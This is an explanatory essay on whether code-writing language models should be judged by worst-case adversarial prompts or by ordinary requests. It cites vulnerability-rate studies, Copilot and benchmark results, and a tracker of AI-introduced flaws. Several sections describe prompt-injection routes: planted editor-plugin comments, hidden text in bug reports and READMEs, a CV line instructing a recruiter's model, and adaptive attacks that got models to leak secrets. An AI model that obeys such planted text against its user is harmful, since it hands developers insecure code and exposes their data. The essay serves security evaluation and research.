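# Insecure code from language models under adversarial prompts, and how much weight rare inputs deserve

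## What counts as insecure code and as an adversarial prompt

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write much of programmers' code. Some of that code works as intended but has a flaw that lets an outsider read private data or take over a machine. Models produce such code in response to both ordinary requests and requests that an attacker has worded or altered to cause the flaw. Security researchers disagree about how much the attacker's requests should count when they evaluate a model, because those requests seem to be rare. A small database query can illustrate most of the terms needed to follow this disagreement.

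Suppose a developer asks for a search function that lets a logged-in customer look up items, but only the customer's own. The model might paste the customer's input straight into the command for the database:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND itemname = '" + item + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

Or it might leave placeholders, the question marks below, and hand over the values separately:

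```python
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
db.execute(query, (user, item))
```

A test that logs in as Ann, searches for "lamp" and expects Ann's lamp will pass on both versions. But if a customer types a quotation mark into the pasted version, the mark ends the item name early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, from which the pasted query is adapted, describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can add a condition that is true of every row, which cancels the restriction to one owner and returns everybody's items. On some database servers, the attacker can also append a second command that deletes them. With placeholders, the database already has the full command and takes the input only as a value, so nothing a customer types can become an instruction.

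If someone had thought to test the pasted version with the surname O'Reilly, the test would have exposed the flaw, because an apostrophe in an ordinary name also breaks the query.

### Weaknesses and how researchers count them

The American non-profit MITRE runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type of software weakness a number. The pasted query is CWE-89, SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. A password written into the source code is CWE-798. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, help to introduce a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can actually use. If only the developer can reach the search box, the pasted query is still a weakness but hardly a vulnerability. A publicly known vulnerability in a particular product gets a CVE number instead,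 as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. Snippets that a model writes in an experiment belong to no product, so researchers label them with CWEs. They usually still call the snippets "vulnerable", which is harmless as long as the reader remembers that nobody has attacked them.

To find weaknesses in thousands of snippets, researchers mostly use a static analyser, such as CodeQL or Bandit, which scans code without running it. For the pasted query, a good analyser has to trace outside input from the line where it enters the program to the line where the finished command goes to the database. It can lose track of the input along the way and miss a real vulnerability, or it can raise a false alarm. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) points out that some parts of a query do not accept placeholders, so even a careful programmer sometimes has to build the string by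 hand, and a crude analyser will flag the result.

An analyser also does not check whether the program does its job, so it may pass code that does not work, as Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. For example, an empty function would pass a check for SQL injection. Some researchers therefore report a secure-and-functional rate, the share of programs that pass their tests and have none of the weaknesses checked.

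The more common measure is the vulnerability rate. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, define it for a model that fills a gap in existing code. Take a task, let the model complete it many times, and have a judge mark each finished program 1 if it is insecure and 0 if it is not. Average the marks, then average over all the tasks. In symbols:

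$$\text{vulRate}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,s)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim G(p,s)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{vul}}(p+c+s)\big]\Big]$$

Here G is the model, p and s are the code before and after the gap, c is the completion, D is the collection of tasks, and 1_vul is the judge, typically a static analyser. For example, if a model completes each of ten tasks twenty times and the judge flags 30 of the 200 programs, the vulnerability rate is 15%.

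D contains only tasks that a programmer could solve either securely or insecurely, such as the search function, so the 15% is not the share of all the model's code that is insecure. D would exclude a task like sorting a list of names.

The vulnerability rate also depends on the prompts. Jenko and colleagues describe an attack as a function f that alters a query q before it reaches the model, so that the attacked model is G(f(q)), and they apply the same formula to it. The same model therefore has one vulnerability rate on unaltered prompts and another on altered ones. Much of the dispute is about which prompts should be counted in the rate.

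### Who wrote the text, and who gets hurt

Here, an adversarial prompt is text chosen, by anyone, to make a model write vulnerable code. Security researchers use a threat model to specify who the attacker is, what they can change and what they want. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

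The simplest case is a user who knowingly asks for vulnerable code. A lecturer might want the pasted query for an exercise, and a tester might want it to try out an analyser. Neither is harmed, and both could have written the two lines themselves. If the user passes the code on, for example by publishing a booby-trapped library, it harms the people who install it. Tessa and colleagues adopt a similar threat model. Their attacker has only query access to a model that its provider advertises as secure, and wants it to produce insecure code, whether or not the code runs. They accept that the attacker may not be harmed, and say the damage is to the provider's reputation and to the software that others build on the code. But code that does not run can do little damage, so an attack that succeeds by this standard is better evidence about the model's training than about harm to anyone.

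Adversarial text can also come from a third party, without the developer's knowledge. In the threat model of Jenko and colleagues, a malicious plug-in for the developer's code editor adds a short comment to every request, just above the line that the model is about to complete. The attacker wants the developer to accept insecure code, so the code must otherwise work and arrive as fast as usual. In their example, the model suggests a placeholder in a query until the comment is added, then pastes the value directly into the query instead. The victims are the developer, who never sees the comment, and anyone who uses the finished program.

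A third party can also leave text where a model will find it, without using a plug-in. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes how this works on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. Anyone with an account can file a bug report. The agents that read it, meaning models that can run commands and change files, often belong to the project's maintainers, so an attack through a bug report hits the project. Maintainers write the README file, which introduces the project, and visitors' agents read it, so the likely victim of an attack there is a visitor. The attacker's text may be in a comment that GitHub does not display but that the agent receives in full.

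Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. The same instruction to skip a check is configuration when it comes from the project's owner and an attack when it comes from a stranger, so a search for suspicious phrases cannot tell the two apart.

A prompt can produce insecure code without being adversarial. A developer in a hurry might delete the explanatory comments from a file, or phrase a request as a beginner's question, and the model might answer with the pasted query. This prompt is not adversarial because nobody chose the wording to produce a vulnerability, even if an attacker elsewhere is using the same words. Tessa and colleagues build their tests from changes of this sort, which they say developers might introduce by accident and adversaries might exploit on purpose. Some of these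 changes are more likely to be accidental than others. Many people write like beginners, but far fewer would accidentally turn an instruction to validate input into an instruction to disable validation. The two kinds of prompt should have separate frequency estimates, since how often a prompt appears in real use depends a good deal on which kind it is.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Much of the writing on these attacks uses the term "prompt injection", but authors define it differently. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, applies it in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* whenever a user's prompt changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Taken literally, that includes clumsy wording from a user who means no harm. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to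 2022 and uses it more narrowly, only for applications whose developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then trust the response as though a firm boundary separated the two.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* gives NIST's definition, in which a user enters text that causes the model to do something unintended or unauthorised. One example is a user who persuades a security-trained model to write the pasted query. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. The term appears in the full title of a 2023 paper, *Not what you've signed up for*. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve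 it. The bug report with a hidden comment is also an indirect injection.

This closely resembles the database query, because in both cases text from a stranger ends up where the system takes instructions. But David C argues that the comparison misleads people about the cure. A database can use placeholders to keep commands separate from values. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one part as an instruction and another as data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve this problem, and advises limiting what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

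Prompt injection and adversarial prompts overlap only partly. An attacker who hides a comment to make an agent reveal a password is using indirect prompt injection, but isn't trying to elicit vulnerable code. A count of all prompt injections will therefore overstate how often attackers try to elicit such code.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

"Rare" can describe a model's input or its output. A rare input is one that people seldom send, though it may fail every time. A rare output comes from a prompt that may be common but goes wrong only once in a great many tries. Models pick their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can yield a placeholder on one try and a pasted string on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability.

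A rare attack that always works can do as much damage as a common request that seldom goes wrong. If a coding assistant handles ten million requests a day, and planted instructions reach it in one request per million and always work, it writes ten insecure programs a day because of them. If one request in a hundred is for a login form, or 100,000 a day, and one in 10,000 of those results in insecure code, that also produces ten insecure programs a day.

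A tester would have to look for these two failures differently. The planted text shows its effect on the first run, but the tester has to think of it or find it in the wild. The login request is easy to think of, but the tester has to run it many times, since even 10,000 samples give only about a 63% chance of seeing the failure. Attackers can also make the planted text more frequent by pasting it into a thousand more bug reports, whereas they can't control how many other people ask for a login form.

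### What the dispute turns on

The argument depends mostly on three quantities: input frequency, failure rate, and harm per failure. Input frequency is the share of all inputs that are of a given kind. It needs a stated unit, because a share of prompts differs from a share of bug reports. The failure rate is how often the model writes insecure code when it receives such an input. Multiplying the three quantities for each kind of input and adding the results gives the expected harm.

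Harm per failure is the hardest of the three to estimate. The pasted query might be in a script that one person runs at home or in code that queries a shop's whole customer database. The harm may also depend on how the weakness got there. Jenko and colleagues note that an attacker who plants a weakness benefits from knowing in advance which kind to look for, while someone still has to discover an accidental one. But accidental weaknesses can be easy to find. MITRE records that in 2008 a single attack string worked against many different programs and compromised a large number of web servers.

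There are three views on how an evaluation should treat rare cases. The first view is that a model is only as secure as the code it writes under the worst prompt an attacker can find. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) state this view in *Position* as "Security is a worst-case property". The second view is that evaluators should judge a model by the code it writes for the prompts it usually receives, because most of its insecure code comes from those prompts. The third view is that evaluators should estimate before release how often rare failures will occur at the scale of real use, and weight those failures accordingly.

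## The case for judging a model by the worst prompt an attacker can find

Shoppers hardly ever type database code into a shop's search box. If the shop pastes search text straight into a database query, a tester who replayed ten years of real searches might see the query break on an apostrophe, but would almost certainly miss the condition that returns every customer's items. Attackers type that condition because it works, and then try it on other shops. People who judge a model by its worst prompt reason about language models in the same way. Past traffic is a fair guide to future accidents, which arise more or less at random from whatever people happen to send, but an attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and sends it, however rare it used to be.

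An adversarial input becomes more frequent once attackers learn that it works, so an evaluator can't take its frequency from old logs and treat it as a fixed number in the expected-harm sum. An estimate based on last year's traffic may be out of date the day after someone publishes the attack.

Random testing may also never find the input. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so the system would probably appear never to fail. Someone who deliberately searches for the failure has a better chance of finding it. They add that if a strong attacker searches and finds nothing, that is good evidence against accidental failures too. On this argument, even someone who isn't worried about attackers has a reason to test the worst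 case.

### Satan's computer

The argument is older than language models. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham asked why programmers kept getting cryptographic protocols wrong. These are exchanges of about two to five messages that let, say, a cash machine check who a customer is, and a program that short ought to be easy to get right. They explained that an opponent can alter the messages at will, so the programmer is in effect working on a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's. In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), the security writer Bruce Schneier explains that Murphy's computer fails through random errors, while Satan's has an intelligent adversary who makes it fail in the worst way, again and again.

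One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its mainframes were busy. It wrote each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine compared this with the PIN the customer typed. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder found he could change the account number on his own card to someone else's, type his own PIN and take the other person's money. Honest customers don't rewrite their cards, so the bank could have studied years of ordinary withdrawals without seeing the problem. The criminal taught the trick to others, and after at least two trials and some bad publicity the bank moved to fully online checks.

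Flaws like this can stay hidden for years because honest use doesn't trigger them. A protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 let the recipient of a signed key pass it to a third person and pose as the sender. Nobody noticed the flaw until 1994. Another flaw, in a protocol that Needham himself helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen years.

Anderson and Needham also report that in surveys of banking systems and utility meters, the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design or management, a finding less helpful to the worst-case view. One prepaid electricity meter, for example, accepted tokens on which a fraudster could set the price to a fraction of a cent. If software attackers behave similarly, they may not bother to plant weaknesses in code when a model already produces plenty by accident.

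### From protocols to code models

In a June 2026 position paper, Tessa and colleagues apply the worst-case argument to code models. They examine five methods for making models write safer code, whose developers often report that over 80% of the programs on their benchmarks are secure. They say these rates come largely from benign, cooperative prompts, and argue that a system that fails under adversarial prompts is not secure, however well it performs on average. They ask researchers to state their threat models and to test with systematically altered prompts and code.

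The position paper contains little evidence of a bad worst case. In its one experiment on wording, Tessa and colleagues tested a model trained with SafeCoder, one of the five methods, on a task where insecure code could let a web visitor run commands on the server. They had another model reword the prompt as a beginner's question. The share of programs that CodeQL passed fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they call minor sensitivity. But one polite rewording is hardly a search for the worst prompt, so the small drop is weak evidence either way. Their larger audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec used harsher alterations and found far worse results.

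As in their audit, they group vague or informal prompts with hostile ones. Evaluators could handle the vague ones by collecting more realistic requests and averaging over them, so only the hostile prompts give evaluators a reason to look for the worst case.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker has to find a working prompt only once. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) compares mechanical door locks with electronic hotel locks. Each mechanical lock takes skill and time to pick. With electronic locks, one person can find a flaw in the design, write software that makes a key card for every door, and give that software to people with no skill. An adversarial prompt is even easier to pass on, since it is only text. The malicious plug-in of Jenko and colleagues inserts the same comment into every request, so attacking a new victim takes almost no extra work.

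Many developers also use the same few models. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had more than a million users by 2023. Schneier compares house fires, which strike a few homes a year, with floods, which strike the whole neighbourhood or nobody. A prompt that works on a shared model is more like a flood, though attackers can also change their prompts to get round defences. But the comparison overstates the attacker's reach. The attacker still has to get the text in front of the model each time, and can do so only for users who install the plug-in or whose agents read the planted bug report.

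The attacker also benefits from knowing the weakness in advance. Jenko and colleagues usually tune a comment to one type of vulnerability, so an attacker could prepare a way to exploit SQL injection, for example, before any developer had accepted the code. This advantage shrinks if the code ends up in a private program that the attacker can't identify or reach.

This argument matters only if someone has something to gain from an attack. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers wherever incentives exist, but suspect that few people would profit from confusing a self-driving car, for example.

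### If any prompt counts, every model fails

The trouble with judging a model by the worst prompt is that anyone can write that prompt, including people who want vulnerable code for honest reasons. The lecturer who wants the pasted query for an exercise will probably get it. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory* lists WebGoat, a deliberately insecure program for teaching developers about common weaknesses. *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023) takes a stricter view. It reports that ChatGPT refused to write attack code but would write vulnerable code, and considers the two arguably the same ethically, although the lecturer's exercise harms nobody.

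Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the general objection in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. If any input that leads to harmful output counts as a valid attack, then so does asking a model to repeat a harmful text, which reveals no new vulnerability.

A little notation makes the problem plain. As before, f is an attack that alters the queries to a model G. Let A be the set of alterations that the tester allows. The worst-case vulnerability rate is

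$$\text{worstRate}(G, A) = \max_{f \in A}\ \text{vulRate}(G \circ f)$$

where G∘f is the attacked model. Adding more alterations to A can raise this number but never lower it. If A contains every possible text, it contains the lecturer's request, and the rate will be close to 100% for any model that follows instructions. A buyer can't use such a score to choose between models.

The formula lets the attacker choose one alteration for all tasks, which suits a plug-in that inserts the same comment everywhere. A common definition, given by Carlini and colleagues, instead takes the maximum for each input and then averages. The two can differ a lot. Suppose half the tasks are database queries and half are file uploads, and one comment makes the code insecure for all the queries and no uploads, while another does the reverse. An attacker limited to one comment gets insecure code on 50% of tasks,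 while an attacker who can choose a comment for each task gets it on 100%.

### Whose text, how long and how many tries

The solution is to state a threat model and test within it. Carlini and colleagues say that without one, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models. With image classifiers, researchers usually limited how much the attacker could change the picture. Text has no equally natural limit. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always leave the attacker's input unbounded, although they could, for instance, restrict it to prefixes of a fixed length.

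For insecure code, the most important limit is on whose text the tester may change. If the tester leaves the developer's ordinary request alone and adds only text a stranger could have planted, the victim has not asked for the flaw, and the lecturer's case no longer counts as a failure. This limit also settles some ambiguous results. For example, one alteration in the audit by Tessa and colleagues adds a comment that refers to skipping a certificate check. A model that then skips the check has failed only if a stranger planted the comment.

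The verdict can also depend on how many tries an attacker gets. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) counts an attacker as successful if at least one attack works. If each try independently has a 2% chance of working, the attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten tries and an 87% chance in a hundred.

Attackers who learn from their failures do better still. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all of them within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but leaked them all too. If the test had stopped at ten rounds and counted only full disclosure, Claude would have passed. Leaking a secret is a different failure from writing insecure code, but a test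 that caps the number of attempts can miss either one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on a single model, Qwen3-4B, some defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could watch the results and adjust.

The table shows one imaginary code model under increasingly tight limits on the attacker. The percentages are invented, but their order follows from the limits, because each row allows the attacker only part of what the row above allows.

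| Who supplies the adversarial text | Longest text | Practice runs | Insecure programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who may ask for the flaw | Any length | Unlimited | 100% |
| A stranger | Any length | Unlimited | 85% |
| A stranger | One line | Unlimited | 55% |
| A stranger | One line | Ten | 18% |
| Nobody | None | None | 8% |

A buyer who tolerates at most 20% would reject the model under the first three sets of limits and accept it under the last two.

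A vendor could choose limits on the attacker that give a flattering score, so the limits should reflect what attackers can do. Restricting the length of a comment is reasonable if the developer would notice a long one. A cap of ten practice runs is harder to defend, since an attacker can often subscribe to the same service as the victim and practise there in private. Carlini and colleagues also tell testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A pass under narrow limits is weak reassurance because the model may still fail under wider ones, whereas a model that fails under narrow limits will also fail under wider ones.

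### Finding faults without bounding them

Even with sensible limits, testers usually can't compute the maximum in the formula because there are too many texts to try. They report the worst prompt they found, so the true worst case is at least that bad and may be much worse. An average is far easier to measure. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred random samples are often enough.

In tests on leaked secrets, a filter in ordinary application code checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been a random sample of all future ones, we could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.02%. But attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and the next one may try something the testers never thought of.

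The score also depends on how good the testers are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences and raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of them. Most of the defences had originally reported rates near zero. The researchers say they did not set out to measure how hard a defence is to break, so a prompt that takes a minute to find and one that takes a day on a cluster of processors both count as a break, although far fewer people could find the second.

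Carlini and colleagues favour worst-case testing but call robustness a negative goal, because a defender would have to show that no attack works, and the closest anyone can come is to try hard to break the system and fail. They conclude that testers should attack harder. One working attack is enough to refute a claim of security under the stated threat model, and it gives developers something to fix that could have gone unnoticed behind a good average. Rando and colleagues argue that newer models may resist typical attacks better but that worst-case robustness has barely improved, a difference that an average would hide.

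This is a good argument for searching for weaknesses, but a weaker one for ranking models by the worst weakness found. If two models both fail, a buyer still needs to know how much effort each attack took and how many developers it could reach. Testers can supply part of that information by reporting how many attempts they made and how much time and money they spent, including on searches that found nothing.

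## The case for judging a model by the prompts it usually receives

Most of the insecure code that language models write probably comes from ordinary requests, because these far outnumber adversarial ones and models answer many of them insecurely. For example, a developer might ask in plain words for a search function for a shop's website, and the model might write code that pastes the customer's text into the database query. An attacker may then be able to steal customer records through the search box without ever using the model. On this view, testing contrived prompts takes time from the larger problem.

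Ordinary requests could produce far more insecure code than adversarial ones. Suppose one request in ten could be answered with either secure or insecure code, and the model writes insecure code in 40% of those cases. Then 4% of ordinary requests end in insecure code. Even if adversarial prompts always worked, they would have to make up about 4% of all requests, or one in 25, to produce as many insecure programs. The 40% is close to what researchers measured for GitHub Copilot in 2021, but the one in ten is invented. If the true share of risky requests were a hundred times smaller, adversarial prompts would still have to make up about one request in 2,500 to match ordinary ones. Attacks appear to be rare on GitHub, where Nakibly and Babo looked for them.

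### The cheapest way in

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made a similar argument about image recognition. Researchers were then publishing dozens of defences against pictures that an attacker had altered very slightly. A favourite example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and fools the car every time. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks. Gilmer and colleagues did not think a classifier that resisted subtle changes but misread more ordinary signs was clearly an improvement.

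They also looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody would notice, and found no convincing case. People who stream pirated boxing matches, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, because their viewers don't mind the altered picture.

A database query with user input pasted into it is like the fallen stop sign, because it appears without any attacker. A developer who scans for this flaw will often catch it, whichever prompt produced it. Still, Gilmer and colleagues objected to unrealistic attackers and wanted researchers to study realistic ones. They also warned that measuring errors on ordinary data may not reveal how a learned system fails, which counts against testing only usual prompts.

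In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what attackers do in practice. Gradients measure how a model's output shifts when its input changes slightly, and many academic attacks depend on calculating them. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from such an attack. They also studied data from a security company's detector for phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers choose the strategy that takes fewer resources and real defenders deal with the most likely threats first.

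They admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. An attack that went unnoticed would be missing from the incident database, and a page that completely fooled the detector would not be among those it classified with low confidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade a network's defences.

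The finding carries over to code models only in part. Computing gradients takes expertise and usually inside access to the model, whereas anyone can plant a comment in a bug report. An attacker who prefers easy methods might therefore choose an adversarial prompt. That depends on whether planting a flaw takes less money and effort than finding an existing one, and researchers seldom measure either. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. The winners may have worked many more hours even though they made fewer queries.

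Attackers already have many flaws to exploit. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck identified 495 known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, nearly a third of them in content management systems, the software behind many websites. The count doesn't measure how much of the vulnerable code came from a model.

### Copilot in 2021

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) is an early study of how often a code model writes insecure code when nobody is attacking it. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs and asked GitHub Copilot, then in technical preview, for up to 25 ways to finish each. They discarded suggestions that would not compile and judged about 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs vulnerable.

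The researchers wrote each scenario so that a simple working answer could contain one particular weakness, then checked for it, mostly with CodeQL and otherwise by hand. The largest part of the study covered 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. Across its 54 scenarios, 477 of 1,084 programs (44%) were vulnerable, including 50% of those in C and 38% of those in Python. In 24 of the scenarios, Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, which a hurried developer would probably accept, was vulnerable.

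The results varied enormously from task to task, as a few of the scenarios show.

| What Copilot had to write | Weakness checked | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| C code that lists the files in a folder the user names | User input run as a system command | 21 of 21 |
| A Python function that saves a message to a database | SQL injection | 12 of 25 |
| A Python check that a user is a moderator | Credentials written into the source code | 11 of 22 |
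| The same check, with database credentials already loaded from outside the source code | Credentials written into the source code | 1 of 22 |
| A Python redirect that accepts only one web domain | Poorly checked input | 0 of 18 |

The prompt for listing files asked for code that did so safely, but every suggestion was vulnerable. For the moderator check, failures fell from half to almost none when the surrounding code already handled passwords properly. Pearce and colleagues suggest that good practices tend to appear together in the code Copilot learned from. Copilot produces the most likely continuation of what it is given, which may not be the best one. No attacker chose the surrounding code in either version, so a tester who looked only at hostile prompts would miss this effect, which a developer could use immediately.

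Like other vulnerability rates, the 40% applies only to tasks where a mistake was likely, not to all of Copilot's code. The researchers also didn't check whether the programs did what the prompt asked. But they looked for only one weakness per program and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt, so some programs they passed may have had other vulnerabilities.

### Benchmarks that also check whether the code works

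Newer benchmarks test function and security together, because an analyser alone can rate broken code as secure. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing complete backends, the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks, the toolkits programmers build on. Of the eleven models tested, even the leading ones rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

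*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve combinations of agent and model on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests to add features to existing open-source projects. "Vibe coding" means telling an agent what to build and hardly supervising the result. With SWE-Agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. If all the secure solutions also worked, about four in five of the working ones had a vulnerability. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not fix this.

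Nobody wrote these requests to cause a flaw, but they are far from typical, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first implemented with a vulnerability. The humans therefore scored zero on the same measure, so the 11.8% can't show that agents write worse code than people do. The figure also comes from a 2025 model.

The most recent figures come from Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in software and so stands to gain from a high failure rate. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that the security pass rate is still about 55%, which matches the company's often-quoted failure rate of 45%. For the summer edition, the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode tested eleven new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68%, and six of the eleven passed 50–53%. Veracode reports that nearly all the code compiled, which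 is a much weaker test than whether it did what the task required.

Veracode says its average, now 56% across more than 100 models and four years, hasn't moved. An average that keeps counting old models would move slowly even if the new ones were much better, so the top scores are more telling. In October 2025, also on 80 tasks, Veracode (2025) recorded 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, both slightly above the best score of the following summer. At the end of October 2026, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 now led and that progress was slow.

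A plain average over models also gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with millions of users. To estimate how much insecure code reaches developers, a researcher would weight each model by how much code it writes.

Developers do not always catch the flaws before using the code. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* describes an experiment in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, their code worked better in some respects but was not significantly more secure, and many did not notice that it was still insecure.

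All these benchmarks use tasks in which security matters. They are good evidence that models often fail such tasks even without an attacker. They don't show how often developers request such tasks, which anyone who wants to judge models by their usual prompts also needs to know. A benchmark drawn at random from real requests would show this, although most of its tasks would probably be like sorting a list of names and reveal nothing about security.

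### Flaws traced to AI in published software

Insecure code in a benchmark harms nobody, so it helps to look at released software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* publicly tracks vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. One entry concerns a chat-service plug-in for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The plug-in let the owner restrict the agent to approved senders, but if the list was empty, it allowed every sender.

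The Vibe Security Radar starts with a public notice of a vulnerability and finds the commit, or recorded code change, that fixed it. It then uses a tool called git blame to find the earlier commit that wrote the faulty lines. It checks that commit for traces of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model reads the fix to judge whether the AI-written commit caused the vulnerability or merely touched the same file.

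Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the monthly counts for early 2026 as 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the radar found only about 18 in all of 2025, which brings the total to 74. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates that total to 20 March, so the March count covers less than a full month. The radar's dashboard has since raised the total to 78, counting up to 24 March, and rates 43 of those critical or high in severity. Its coverage still stopped at 24 March when Panorama checked some time after mid-July.

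The true number is higher, because some tools leave no trace in a commit and developers can delete the traces that others leave. The Register quotes Hanqing Zhao, who works on the radar, as saying that OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and seems to be largely AI-written, but that most of the traces are gone and the team could confirm only around 20 cases. Zhao calls the total a lower bound. He also says that Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the detected cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so the radar doesn't show which tool is safest.

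Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the radar scanned, or about 11,000, came with a fix to trace. The 78 are 0.7% of those, and that figure leaves out every case where the signature was missing. So it would also be a mistake to divide 78 by all 46,831 and conclude that AI causes 0.2% of vulnerabilities.

The count may have jumped from 6 to 35 because developers were releasing more AI-written code, because more of their tools were signing it, or because people were searching harder for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the growth in published vulnerabilities partly to better visibility and to scrutiny of projects that nobody had examined closely before. The searching has intensified since March. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June and around 2,500 in July, while Securelist reports over 200 for OpenClaw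 alone in the second quarter. If the radar resumed and its count rose sharply, much of the increase could be old flaws that had only just been found.

A more basic limit of the radar, for the dispute over rare prompts, is that it identifies the tool that wrote the faulty lines but doesn't record what the developer asked for. The plug-in with the empty list and the other recent entries look like everyday slips, but an entry would look the same if an attacker had planted a comment that led the model to write the faulty code.

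### What an average can hide

Two models can have the same average failure rate but fail in very different ways. If both write insecure code 10% of the time, one might fail occasionally on every task, while the other gets nine tasks right and always fails on the login page. Copilot's 44% in 2021 was an average of tasks it never got right and tasks it never got wrong, and an attacker would target the ones it never got right.

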